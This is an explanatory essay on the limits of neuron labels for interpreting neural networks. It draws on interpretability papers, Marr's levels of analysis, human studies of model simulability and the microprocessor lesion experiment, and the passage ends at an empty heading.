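# Why labelling individual neurons does not make a neural network interpretable

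## What a neuron label says and what interpretability requires

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a category or a guess at the next word. Engineers choose how its simple units are arranged, but they do not write its rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the numbers connecting the units until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. The resulting program often works well, but nobody can tell how it arrives at its answers by reading its very long list of numbers. Interpretability research tries to explain how it does so.

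Researchers call the units neurons, by loose analogy with nerve cells. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The default function, according to a university lecture by Kang, is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero or, in looser usage, unusually high. Neurons are arranged in layers, each taking in the activations of the layer before, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

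A neuron's activation is a number, so a researcher can run thousands of inputs through a network, note which ones make the neuron fire, and look for a pattern. A short description of that pattern, such as "fires on years" or "detects dogs", is called a neuron label. In some networks, almost every neuron has one. Whether this means that somebody understands the network depends on what a label establishes and on what understanding a network requires, which people have taken to mean several different things.

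### What a label claims

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, wrote the claim down exactly. They treat a label E as the name of a set of inputs. For a language model the inputs are strings of text, so the label "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for a set that contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with roundabout expressions such as "the year before 2002". To say that E explains a neuron *a* is then to say that, for every input *q* in some test collection,

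*a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* is in the set that E describes.

Labelling a neuron means claiming that it fires on every input the label describes and on no others. The claim is false if the neuron doesn't fire on an input the label describes, such as "2001", or if it fires on one the label doesn't describe, such as "pizza".

A label is accurate if the neuron fires on all the inputs the label describes and only on those. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates these two conditions with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat. The label "dog" meets the first condition, because the neuron fires on every dog, but fails the second, because it also fires on the cat. The label "animal" meets the second condition but fails the first, because the neuron doesn't fire on the bear, the monkey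 or the flamingo. "Pet" meets both. According to the paper, perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people the inputs on which the neuron fires most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. This tests only the second condition, so "animal" would pass, and so would "picture".

Language models, rather than people, now write many neuron labels. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reprints a prompt for this. The prompt contains a short text with the neuron's activation beside each word or fragment, on a scale from 0 to 10, and a request to summarise in one sentence what the neuron is looking for. One neuron scores 6 on "networks", 4 on "Internet" and "telecommunications" and 2 on "information", and its label is "Terminologies related to computer networks". The prompt does not include the neuron's outgoing weights, so the label cannot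 describe them. The prompt's standard for describing when a neuron fires is also a little loose. One of its worked answers describes a neuron that scores 2 on "warm" and 6 on "affecting" as responding to present-tense verbs ending in "ing", which leaves out "warm".

Labels written in English can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not cover question marks. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might mean Italian food, pizza ingredients, or both, and "between 2000 and 2003" leaves it unclear whether the end years count. They suggest that a programming language might work better than English, though readers would need training. Some neurons, called polysemantic, fire on several unrelated things, so no short label is true of them.

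Even a perfect label describes only the computation from the input to the neuron, not what happens after the neuron fires. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of most neuron labels as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. Huang and colleagues distinguish between *encoding* and *using* a concept. A network encodes a concept in a neuron if the neuron's firing corresponds to the concept, and uses it there if the network's behaviour depends on that firing. They point out that neurons in an early layer may fire when a number is present while neurons in later layers fire in the course of comparing two numbers, and the label "numerical values" could fit both.

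### Simulability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

"Interpretable" is a looser word than "label". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found papers that called models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that anyone making this claim should first define it. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training procedure.

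For the whole model, the property is simulability (Lipton writes "simulatability"). In the strictest sense, a model is simulable if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. More practically, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. A linear model with five inputs easily meets this standard, since it only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

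However, a large model can sometimes make a prediction in only a few steps. Lipton therefore suggests that simulability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the length of a single computation. For example, a decision tree is a flowchart of questions, and a full tree of yes-or-no questions twenty levels deep has a little over a million leaves. Nobody can hold that in mind, yet any one prediction takes only twenty questions. A linear model with 10,000 inputs does badly on both measures. At five seconds per multiplication, a single prediction would take someone about fourteen hours.

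In Lipton's view, linear models and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, though people usually talked as if they were. A large enough linear model, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree, he argued, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. What counts as a "reasonable" time to work through a model's calculations is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that estimates can differ by only several orders of magnitude. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) adopted Lipton's categories in a large survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and added that the audience matters, since an explanation that is clear to one reader may be useless to another.

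A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In Lipton's example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of association between one input and the outcome. The inputs must also be understandable, which rules out models that use heavily engineered or anonymous ones. Lipton also warns against accepting such explanations without question. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weak immune system, so the plain-language reading of the weight ("vaccination raises risk") would change with the model's other inputs.

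Labelling neurons is an attempt at decomposability, and it partly succeeds. Lipton's definition covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs, but a label describes one neuron's activation and leaves out the weights. Weights far outnumber neurons. If 1,000 neurons in one layer all feed 1,000 neurons in the next, there are 2,000 activations to label and a million weights between them. A network could therefore have a true label on every neuron and still be far from decomposable.

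Lipton's last notion, algorithmic transparency, is about training. For a linear model, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface, which is the model's error as a function of its parameters. They can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even for a dataset nobody has seen yet. Deep learning offers no such guarantee. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) instead uses the phrase to mean a user's ability to understand the procedure by which a model produces its output, such as finding the most similar stored case and copying its category. A neuron label has no bearing on algorithmic transparency in Lipton's stricter sense, because it describes a network that has already been trained.

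### Functional understanding

A person can step through every calculation in a small model and still not know what the model is for. Suppose a clerk is told to take a number, subtract 32, multiply by five and divide by nine. The clerk can follow every step perfectly and describe it in plain words, yet might never notice that the procedure converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. The clerk lacks functional understanding. For a neural network, this means knowing what the network or a group of its parts computes, and what that computation is for, at a level above single units.

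"Function" here can mean either the role a part has in the whole or the problem the whole solves. Subtracting 32 lines up the freezing points of the two scales, while the list as a whole converts temperatures. Someone might know that the list converts temperatures without knowing what subtracting 32 does.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) focus mostly on the roles that components play in a trained system. They use "functional understanding" for knowledge of how the whole system works, and they look for it in the system's functional organisation, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter to its behaviour. A component may be a single neuron, a circuit or a pattern spread over many neurons. Rabiza, who argues for the same kind of explanation, likewise lists neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns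 as candidates.

Studying single neurons can sometimes explain a network's behaviour. Kästner and Crook cite CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When people stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in the model that responded both to images and to written text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. This explanation goes beyond describing when the neurons fire, because it works only if the classification depends on them.

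According to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, neurons and other obvious structural components often fail to map cleanly onto meaningful roles. They think the best way to divide up a network depends on what a researcher wants to predict or change, so they do not propose another level as the right one in place of the neuron. Biologists likewise study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true way to divide up an animal.

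David Marr, who worked on vision in the 1970s, contributed most to the study of the problem that a whole system solves. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) complained that his colleagues had learned much about the individual nerve cell but "deceivingly little about the meaning of the circuits they compose". He proposed describing any information-processing system at several levels, four in that paper and three in the more famous version in *Vision* (Marr, 1982). Of the three levels, the top one describes the problem, meaning what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The middle one describes the algorithm, meaning how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The bottom one describes the physical implementation.

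Marr's example was a cash register. It adds because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and a returned item should cancel out. Together, these conditions define addition. The machine's algorithm might be the one taught in school, which adds the rightmost digits first and carries. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm, though the physical process is different. A complete description of the wiring would not explain why the machine adds prices instead of multiplying them.

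Marr was arguing against the physiologist Horace Barlow, who proposed in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) that the nervous system should be understood at the level of cells. Barlow held that a description of how single cells influence and respond to other cells would be "a complete enough description for functional understanding". Because that description includes the interactions between cells, even this classic defence of the single unit involves more than a neuron label provides. Marr agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do, but objected that a list of cells and influences leaves out the problem being solved, and that thinking about cells alone had made people careless. For example, physiologists had named certain cells in the eye "blob detectors", although the same cells also respond to a line, an edge or two blobs. On Marr's account, those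 cells filter the whole image, and their response to blobs is one by-product of that filtering.

Marr's scheme may not carry over to artificial networks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that some advocates of neural networks as models of human thought doubt whether many aspects of behaviour have a functional explanation. If they are right, researchers will sometimes find no neat problem that a group of neurons solves, even when their methods are sound. The levels can also be filled in trivially. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that, before anyone has interpreted a trained network, one can only call its internal vectors the "representations" and the run from input to output the "algorithm", which is true but useless. The levels still help to classify research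 methods. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) places the measurement of selectivity, meaning what a unit responds to more than to other things, at the level of implementation. Labelling neurons is a method of that kind, so it belongs at the same level.

### Two neurons, three functions

An illustration small enough to check by hand shows how much a correct label can leave open. Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two hidden neurons:

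h1 = ReLU(*a* + *b*)

h2 = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

The neuron h1 fires when at least one input is on, and h2 fires when both are. These descriptions have no exceptions, so they are perfect labels in the sense of Huang and colleagues. We can attach an output that takes a weighted sum of the two activations, and try three choices of weights.

| *a* | *b* | h1 | h2 | Output h2 | Output h1 − h2 | Output h1 − 2·h2 |
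|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | | | | AND | OR | XOR |

One network computes AND (1 when both inputs are on), another computes OR (1 when at least one is), and the last computes XOR (1 when exactly one is). XOR is the standard example of why networks need hidden neurons. *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025) explains that the inputs that should give 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, so no single straight line can separate them from the rest. All three networks have the same hidden neurons with the same labels, and they compute different functions only because their output weights differ.

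Labels are not enough to show what the network computes, even together with the weights. Someone who has both, and who reads each label as 1 when it applies and 0 when it does not, will calculate the output h1 − h2 as 1 − 1 = 0 when both inputs are on and conclude that the network computes XOR. The network computes OR, because h1 is 2 when both inputs are on, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. The label for h1 correctly describes when it fires but omits this value.

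Removing a neuron can also have different effects in different networks, even when its label is the same. If h2 is fixed at zero, the AND network outputs 0 for every input. The OR network still gives a positive output exactly when it should, but its output is 2 instead of 1 when both inputs are on. The XOR network now gives a positive output when both inputs are on, so it behaves like OR. A researcher who ran this test on a neuron labelled "both inputs are on" would correctly report that in the AND network it is indispensable, in the OR network it barely matters, and in the XOR network it cancels the response when both inputs are on.

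The labels rule out some functions. When both inputs are off, both neurons are inactive, so no choice of output weights can produce a 1 in the first row, and the network cannot compute a function such as "neither input is on". But this is far from enough to determine which function the network does compute.

It is even harder to work out from neuron labels what problem the network solves. XOR is the right function for a lamp at the top of a staircase with a switch on each floor, because flipping either switch should always change the lamp. It is also the right function for checking whether two copies of a digit disagree. The neurons, weights and completed table don't determine which of these the network is for. The function doesn't determine the neurons either. ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*) also computes XOR, but its two neurons are labelled "*a* is on without *b*" and "*b* is on without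 *a*". In Marr's terms, this network solves the same problem with a different algorithm.

This raises three questions about any labelled network. Can someone predict from a unit's label when it fires? Can they tell how its firing affects the output? Can they tell how it combines with the other units? The labels for h1 and h2 are enough to answer the first question, apart from the size of the activation, but not the other two. In this network, anyone can find the missing answers by filling in four rows. A network that reads text has too many possible inputs to list, and the larger ones have billions of weights, so the answers have to come from experiments on the network itself.

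## Models whose every part has a name, and what people can predict from them

A neuron gets its label after training, and the label doesn't include its weights. In some other models, every part has a name from the start. In a linear regression that predicts house prices, each weight belongs to a named input, such as the number of bathrooms, and gives the change in predicted price, in dollars, for each additional bathroom. In a decision tree, every question is about a named input. If naming the parts were enough to make a model understandable, people should find it easy to predict the outputs of these models.

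Researchers often judge whether a model is interpretable by its type. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They classified decision trees under simulability and linear regressions under decomposability. They used a tree's size or a linear model's sparsity as a proxy for interpretability and did not test any people. Other teams have tested such models with volunteers.

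### Apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, square footage and maintenance fee, and the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Only the presentation of the model differed. Some people got a model that used two of the facts and others got one that used all eight. In each group, some saw the model's weights and the rest saw only its prediction.

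The two-feature model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000, or $1.0 million after rounding. People can do this sum by hand. Even here, the $260,000 has no obvious meaning, though the instructions named it an "adjustment factor".

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, people with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two weights made the smallest errors in guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers had expected. People who could see all eight weights made the largest errors, larger even than those of people who saw no weights. Both models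 were fully labelled, but the eight-feature model took more arithmetic. It also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, to correct for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers suspected that some participants took this for a mistake. Lipton had warned of the same problem with the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. The model's high weight on bathrooms made it easy to construct such cases. A real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. The researchers then invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model valued at about $1.5 million. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the $816,000 the model would have predicted with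 only one.

People who could read "$350,000" next to "bathrooms" were worse at catching this than people who could not see the weights. Their estimates for the invented apartment stayed closer to the model's inflated price. That apartment has no true price, but people who worked without a model also gave lower estimates. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and all the prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

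In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own price for every apartment before they had heard of the model, and seeing the model's weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but the researchers found no significant difference with it. They think the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual combination. They also suspected that people who had just worked out the model's price correctly were anchored to it, which would mean that simulating the model well made its mistake harder to see. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the harm remained, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

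The weights did help the researchers, who used them to design the trap and point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Visible, named weights seem useful to someone looking for a model's errors, and much less useful to a layperson pricing apartments. The experiments covered only laypeople and a single task, so doctors or data scientists might do better.

### Longer calculations and harder formulas

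The number of steps matters more generally. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to run decision trees, logistic regressions (linear models that answer yes or no) and tiny neural networks by hand. For the neural networks, a worksheet led people through the arithmetic of each neuron. Participants then had to say what the model would output if one input changed slightly.

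The researchers counted the operations each model performed on each input. In one of their decision trees, an input that reached its answer after five questions took 17 operations, and one that needed ten questions took 32. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, and the largest neural networks took them to the limit of what they could work through. The results fitted the common view that trees and logistic regressions are easier to work through than neural networks.

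Nothing in these models had a meaningful name. The inputs were called *a*, *b* and *c*, and the researchers made up the data so that nobody could use outside knowledge. People could still run the smaller models, because that takes only the numbers and the rules for combining them. So people can simulate some models without meaningful labels, and the eight-feature price model was hard to simulate even though every part of it was labelled.

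It also matters which operations a model combines. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, generated 1,000 random formulas and used them in an online quiz, with four questions on simulability and four on decomposability for each respondent. In one simulability question, respondents saw the formula (5*x*₁ + 1) / cos(*x*₂ − 3.14), with *x*₁ = 8 and *x*₂ = 6.28, and had to pick which of four numbers was closest to the output. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is about −1, so the answer is −41. In one decomposability question, they had to say how the formula 5√sin(*x* − 3.14) behaves as *x* goes from −1 to 1. When *x* is above zero, the sine is negative and has no real square root, so the formula is undefined over half the range. It is bounded where it is defined.

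The quiz drew 334 responses, or 2,672 answers, mostly from people the team reached through research departments, Reddit and Twitter. For each kind of formula, the team multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence, and then fitted a simple model to the result, as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive non-arithmetic operations

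Size counts the variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations are sines, cosines, powers and roots, and the last term counts those applied directly to one another. Under this formula, adding a variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points. Wrapping an expression in a sine lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the expression is already a cosine. Most respondents presumably knew what sines and cosines are, but they found it hard to follow one applied to the other.

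The quiz asked about simulability and decomposability separately, but the team pooled the answers before fitting the score because it assumed both measured interpretability equally well. We therefore can't tell from the formula whether nested sines make it harder to calculate an output, to describe how one variable affects it, or both. The formula is also rough, since the fit used 73 data points and was off by 26% on average.

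### Explanations for models that nobody can run by hand

Most neural networks are too large to work through on a worksheet, so researchers usually attach an explanation to a model's answers and test whether it helps people predict other answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first such tests that isolated the effect of the explanation. Their participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In a forward test, people studied some of the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to an edited version of the input. People did each test first without explanations and then with them.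 Half of the model's answers in the tests were wrong, so nobody could do well just by knowing the right answer.

The study compared five kinds of explanation, using 2,166 responses. One of them, LIME, fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around a single input and shows the user a few named inputs with their weights. In effect, it turns a local piece of the network into something like the apartment model. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. Another method, which shows the user the most similar example that the model has stored, raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests. No method clearly helped with film reviews. The study tested each method on two kinds of data and two kinds of test, which makes twenty overlapping comparisons. About one in twenty would pass the usual threshold for significance by luck, so the two improvements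 are less certain than they look.

In one failure, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and an edited version with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" as negative. LIME had listed five words from the original, including all three that changed, but gave each a tiny weight, so nobody could have guessed from the weights that the edit would flip the network's rating. Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate the explanations, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions.

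A language model's explanations of its own answers can make people much more confident in predicting its behavior without making them much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without seeing its explanation of its original answer. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations gave people a rule they could apply to the follow-up question, but others included a plausible detail that led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

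Because human participants are expensive, many studies now use a language model to play the person. The largest recent study of this kind is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They took 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and had five other language models predict their answers to 7,000 slightly altered questions about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The predictors did this once without the original answer's explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

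gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, going from 80% to 85% closes a quarter of the gap. Depending on the model, the explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap, a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanation helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, so the gain does not come only from general knowledge about the question. However, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

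These results don't necessarily apply to people. When Hong and Roth gave language models the same yes-or-no questions as their volunteers, the two groups agreed only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Language models may also predict well without using the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the method of *ConSim* (2025), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, in which a language model learns from examples and explanations how a text classifier behaves and then predicts its outputs. As in the 2020 study, half of the classifier's answers were wrong. A language model given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no information about the classifier, still scored above 70% on several datasets, so it must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations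 changed the scores little.

The quality of the labels hardly affected the scores. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both led to the same average score. *ConSim* had tried to prevent such shortcuts by replacing the class names with "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on. Poché and colleagues then wrote a fake explanation that only gave away each class's real name, and it beat every genuine method, including one that used individual neurons as its concepts. The language models given the explanations were fairly small, with up to 15 billion parameters, so stronger ones may make better use of them. Even so, a high score in such a test can mean that the labels are informative about the subject matter without being informative about the model.

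### When nothing guarantees that the names fit

The input called "bathrooms" in the price model was clearly the number of bathrooms, but in larger models the names can be wrong. For this reason, some AI alignment researchers have argued that models built from logic or probability are no easier to understand than neural networks.

The main example is the Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. In a standard example, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand, but the calculations don't use the variables' names. If we replace "season" and "sprinkler" with random strings of letters, the model gives the same probabilities. The same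 diagram could just as well describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work.

According to this argument, understanding a model means knowing what its internal parts correspond to in the world, and a node's name is only somebody's claim about that. Checking whether a node called "tree" really tracks trees takes the same work as checking an unnamed neuron that seems to respond to trees. The name may do harm by making people think this work is finished, whereas with a neural network it is obvious that nobody knows what the parts mean.

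One reply is that Bayes nets usually have fewer parts. If one model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the first is easier to understand. But the advantage would matter much less between a trillion parameters and a quadrillion, and defenders of the argument expect a model of the whole world to be on that scale. The tables in a Bayes net also grow quickly as variables gain more connections. A yes-or-no variable needs a table of four rows if two such variables point to it, and more than a million rows if twenty do.

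Another reply is that we know in advance what kind of calculation a Bayes net performs, because it is built to combine evidence by the rules of probability. If researchers found that a neural network was doing the same thing on some huge hidden diagram, they would regard this as great progress, even if they couldn't yet read the diagram. This seems the strongest of the replies, because it doesn't depend on the names and concerns how the parts work together, which neuron labels leave out. But knowing the kind of calculation doesn't let a person predict the output. Someone can trace any one decision through an enormous decision tree and still have little idea what the tree would do with an unfamiliar input.

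The most direct reply is that people can fix the meanings of the names by design. If an engineer takes "season" from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, the names mean what they appear to mean. Video game engines and epidemic simulators contain far more than one person can hold in mind, yet people built them from parts they understood. Even in ordinary software, variables come to hold something other than what their names suggest, which causes many bugs. But when a training procedure creates the intermediate nodes, nobody has fixed their meaning, so someone has to find it out afterwards, as with neurons.

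People disagree partly about what "interpretable" should mean. Suppose a program detects trees with a part called "tree" that looks for green pixels. Some would call the program interpretable, because anyone who ignores the name and reads the rule can predict its output perfectly, including its failure in an autumn forest. Those who make the argument about names would say it isn't, because the part called "tree" doesn't track trees.

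## A microprocessor studied one transistor at a time

Training creates the parts of a model, so nobody has an independent account of what they do, and it is hard to tell how much a set of labels has missed. One way around this is to label the parts of a machine that people already understand completely, and check whether the labels are enough to recover what they know. Biologists discussed this idea well before AI researchers did.

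In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists studying a radio with the methods they use on cells. They collect many identical radios, sort the components by appearance, break some of them, and record how each break changes the sound. An engineer would instead trace the connections and draw a circuit diagram, from which somebody else could build the radio. Lazebnik also argued that breaking parts doesn't work when the parts are tunable, since a radio can play badly with every component present and intact. This objection applies to neural networks, because every weight is tunable.

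In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real version of this experiment on something more complicated than a radio, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. The Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's video game console all used this chip or a close variant. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced every wire between its 3,510 transistors. From this map, the team built a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor at each moment, accurately enough to run the original games.

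Jonas and Kording simulated a microprocessor running three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as three behaviours of an animal and the transistors as its nerve cells, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience. They had about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each simulated second and could change anything in the simulation, which no one studying a brain can do.

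### What engineers know about the chip

We can explain how the chip works without mentioning individual transistors. An instruction fetcher reads instructions from memory one after another, and a decoder turns each one into signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off. Registers hold one byte each. If the instruction is to add the contents of two registers, the decoder connects them to the arithmetic logic unit, which adds them, and the chip stores the result.

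Engineers can also go down a level at a time. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which consists partly of one-bit adders. A one-bit adder consists of logic gates, and each gate of a few transistors. The one-bit adder handles one column of a sum in binary. It takes a digit from each number, *a* and *b*, and the carry *c* from the column to the right:

sum digit = *a* XOR *b* XOR *c*

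new carry = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND (*a* XOR *b*))

The two-neuron networks described earlier computed AND, OR and XOR, which a microprocessor uses to add binary numbers. When it adds 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the right-hand column gives 0 and carries 1. The next column also gives 0 and carries 1, so the result is 100, or 4.

With this account, an engineer can predict what a fault will do, even to sums and programs that nobody has run. Suppose the carry out of the right-hand column is stuck at 1. Then 4 + 1 comes out as 7, because the fault adds an extra 2. But 3 + 1 still comes out as 4, because that column should carry a 1 anyway. The account also helps with repair. If sums are too big by 2 except when both numbers are odd, the engineer can trace the fault to that carry. Any circuit with the same input and output table can then replace the faulty one, even if its design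 is different. Jonas and Kording describe a similar standard for brains, in which someone understands a region if they can describe its inputs, transformation and outputs accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part.

Nobody needs to work through the chip transistor by transistor to do any of this, and nobody could do so by hand for even one frame of a game. The account therefore gives functional understanding without simulation by hand. Simulating a system on a computer isn't enough to understand it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) repeats two neuroscientists' point that researchers can simulate artificial networks completely, yet most would readily admit to not understanding them.

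### Breaking transistors

Neuroscientists learn a great deal about brains from injuries, so Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn. They forced it to stay on, and checked whether the machine still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. Damaging any of 1,565 transistors made no difference to the three games. Another 1,560 stopped all of them, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

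None of the 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though damaging some of them stops that game and spares the other two, which neuroscientists would usually take seriously as evidence for such a label. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to Donkey Kong. Perhaps only Donkey Kong needed a calculation during start-up that the damage spoiled, just as a stuck carry spoils 4 + 1 and spares 3 + 1. Jonas and Kording thought such results were unlikely to apply to other games.

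Labels for the other groups would be no better. The 1,565 transistors that look unnecessary are unnecessary only for the first frame of three games. Some may look that way because they would have been on whenever it mattered, so forcing them on changed nothing. The label "essential to every game" would cover 1,560 transistors in circuits that do quite different things. Damaging larger parts gives more accurate labels but not much more insight. Destroying the whole graphics chip makes the picture disappear, but Jonas and Kording don't count knowing this as understanding how the graphics work.

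*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had made the same point with an invented case. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those that show no picture, and finds that they all have damaged video cards. The finding is correct and could help someone repair a computer, but it doesn't explain how a video card produces a picture.

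Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from the experiment if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as the same sum, at every step. A transistor whose damage spoiled only addition would then have stood out, but researchers can seldom get a brain to do just one thing.

### Transistors that seem to respond to brightness

The test closest to labelling neurons is the tuning curve, a graph of how strongly a cell responds to different values of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switches from off to on, as if they were a nerve cell's spikes, in windows of 100 time steps while the chip ran Space Invaders. They then compared each count with the brightness of the pixel the machine had just drawn.

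The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on pixel brightness. Some had a single peak at one level, while others had more complicated curves. A neuroscientist would recognise both kinds of curve. A natural label for a transistor that peaked in the middle of the range would be "pixels of medium brightness", and an automated labeller given only these activations would probably write something similar.

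However, Jonas and Kording could check the five transistors whose curves they published against the chip's design, and none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They suspected that the curves reflected different stages of the game. If both the chip's work and the screen change from stage to stage, a transistor involved in that work will seem to respond to the screen. In Brown's similar tale, a neurophysiologist probes a computer's maths processor, finds a point that responds to certain numbers and announces a "number representation area". The point is actually a circuit path that becomes active when one particular bit of a number is active.

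### Looking at many transistors together

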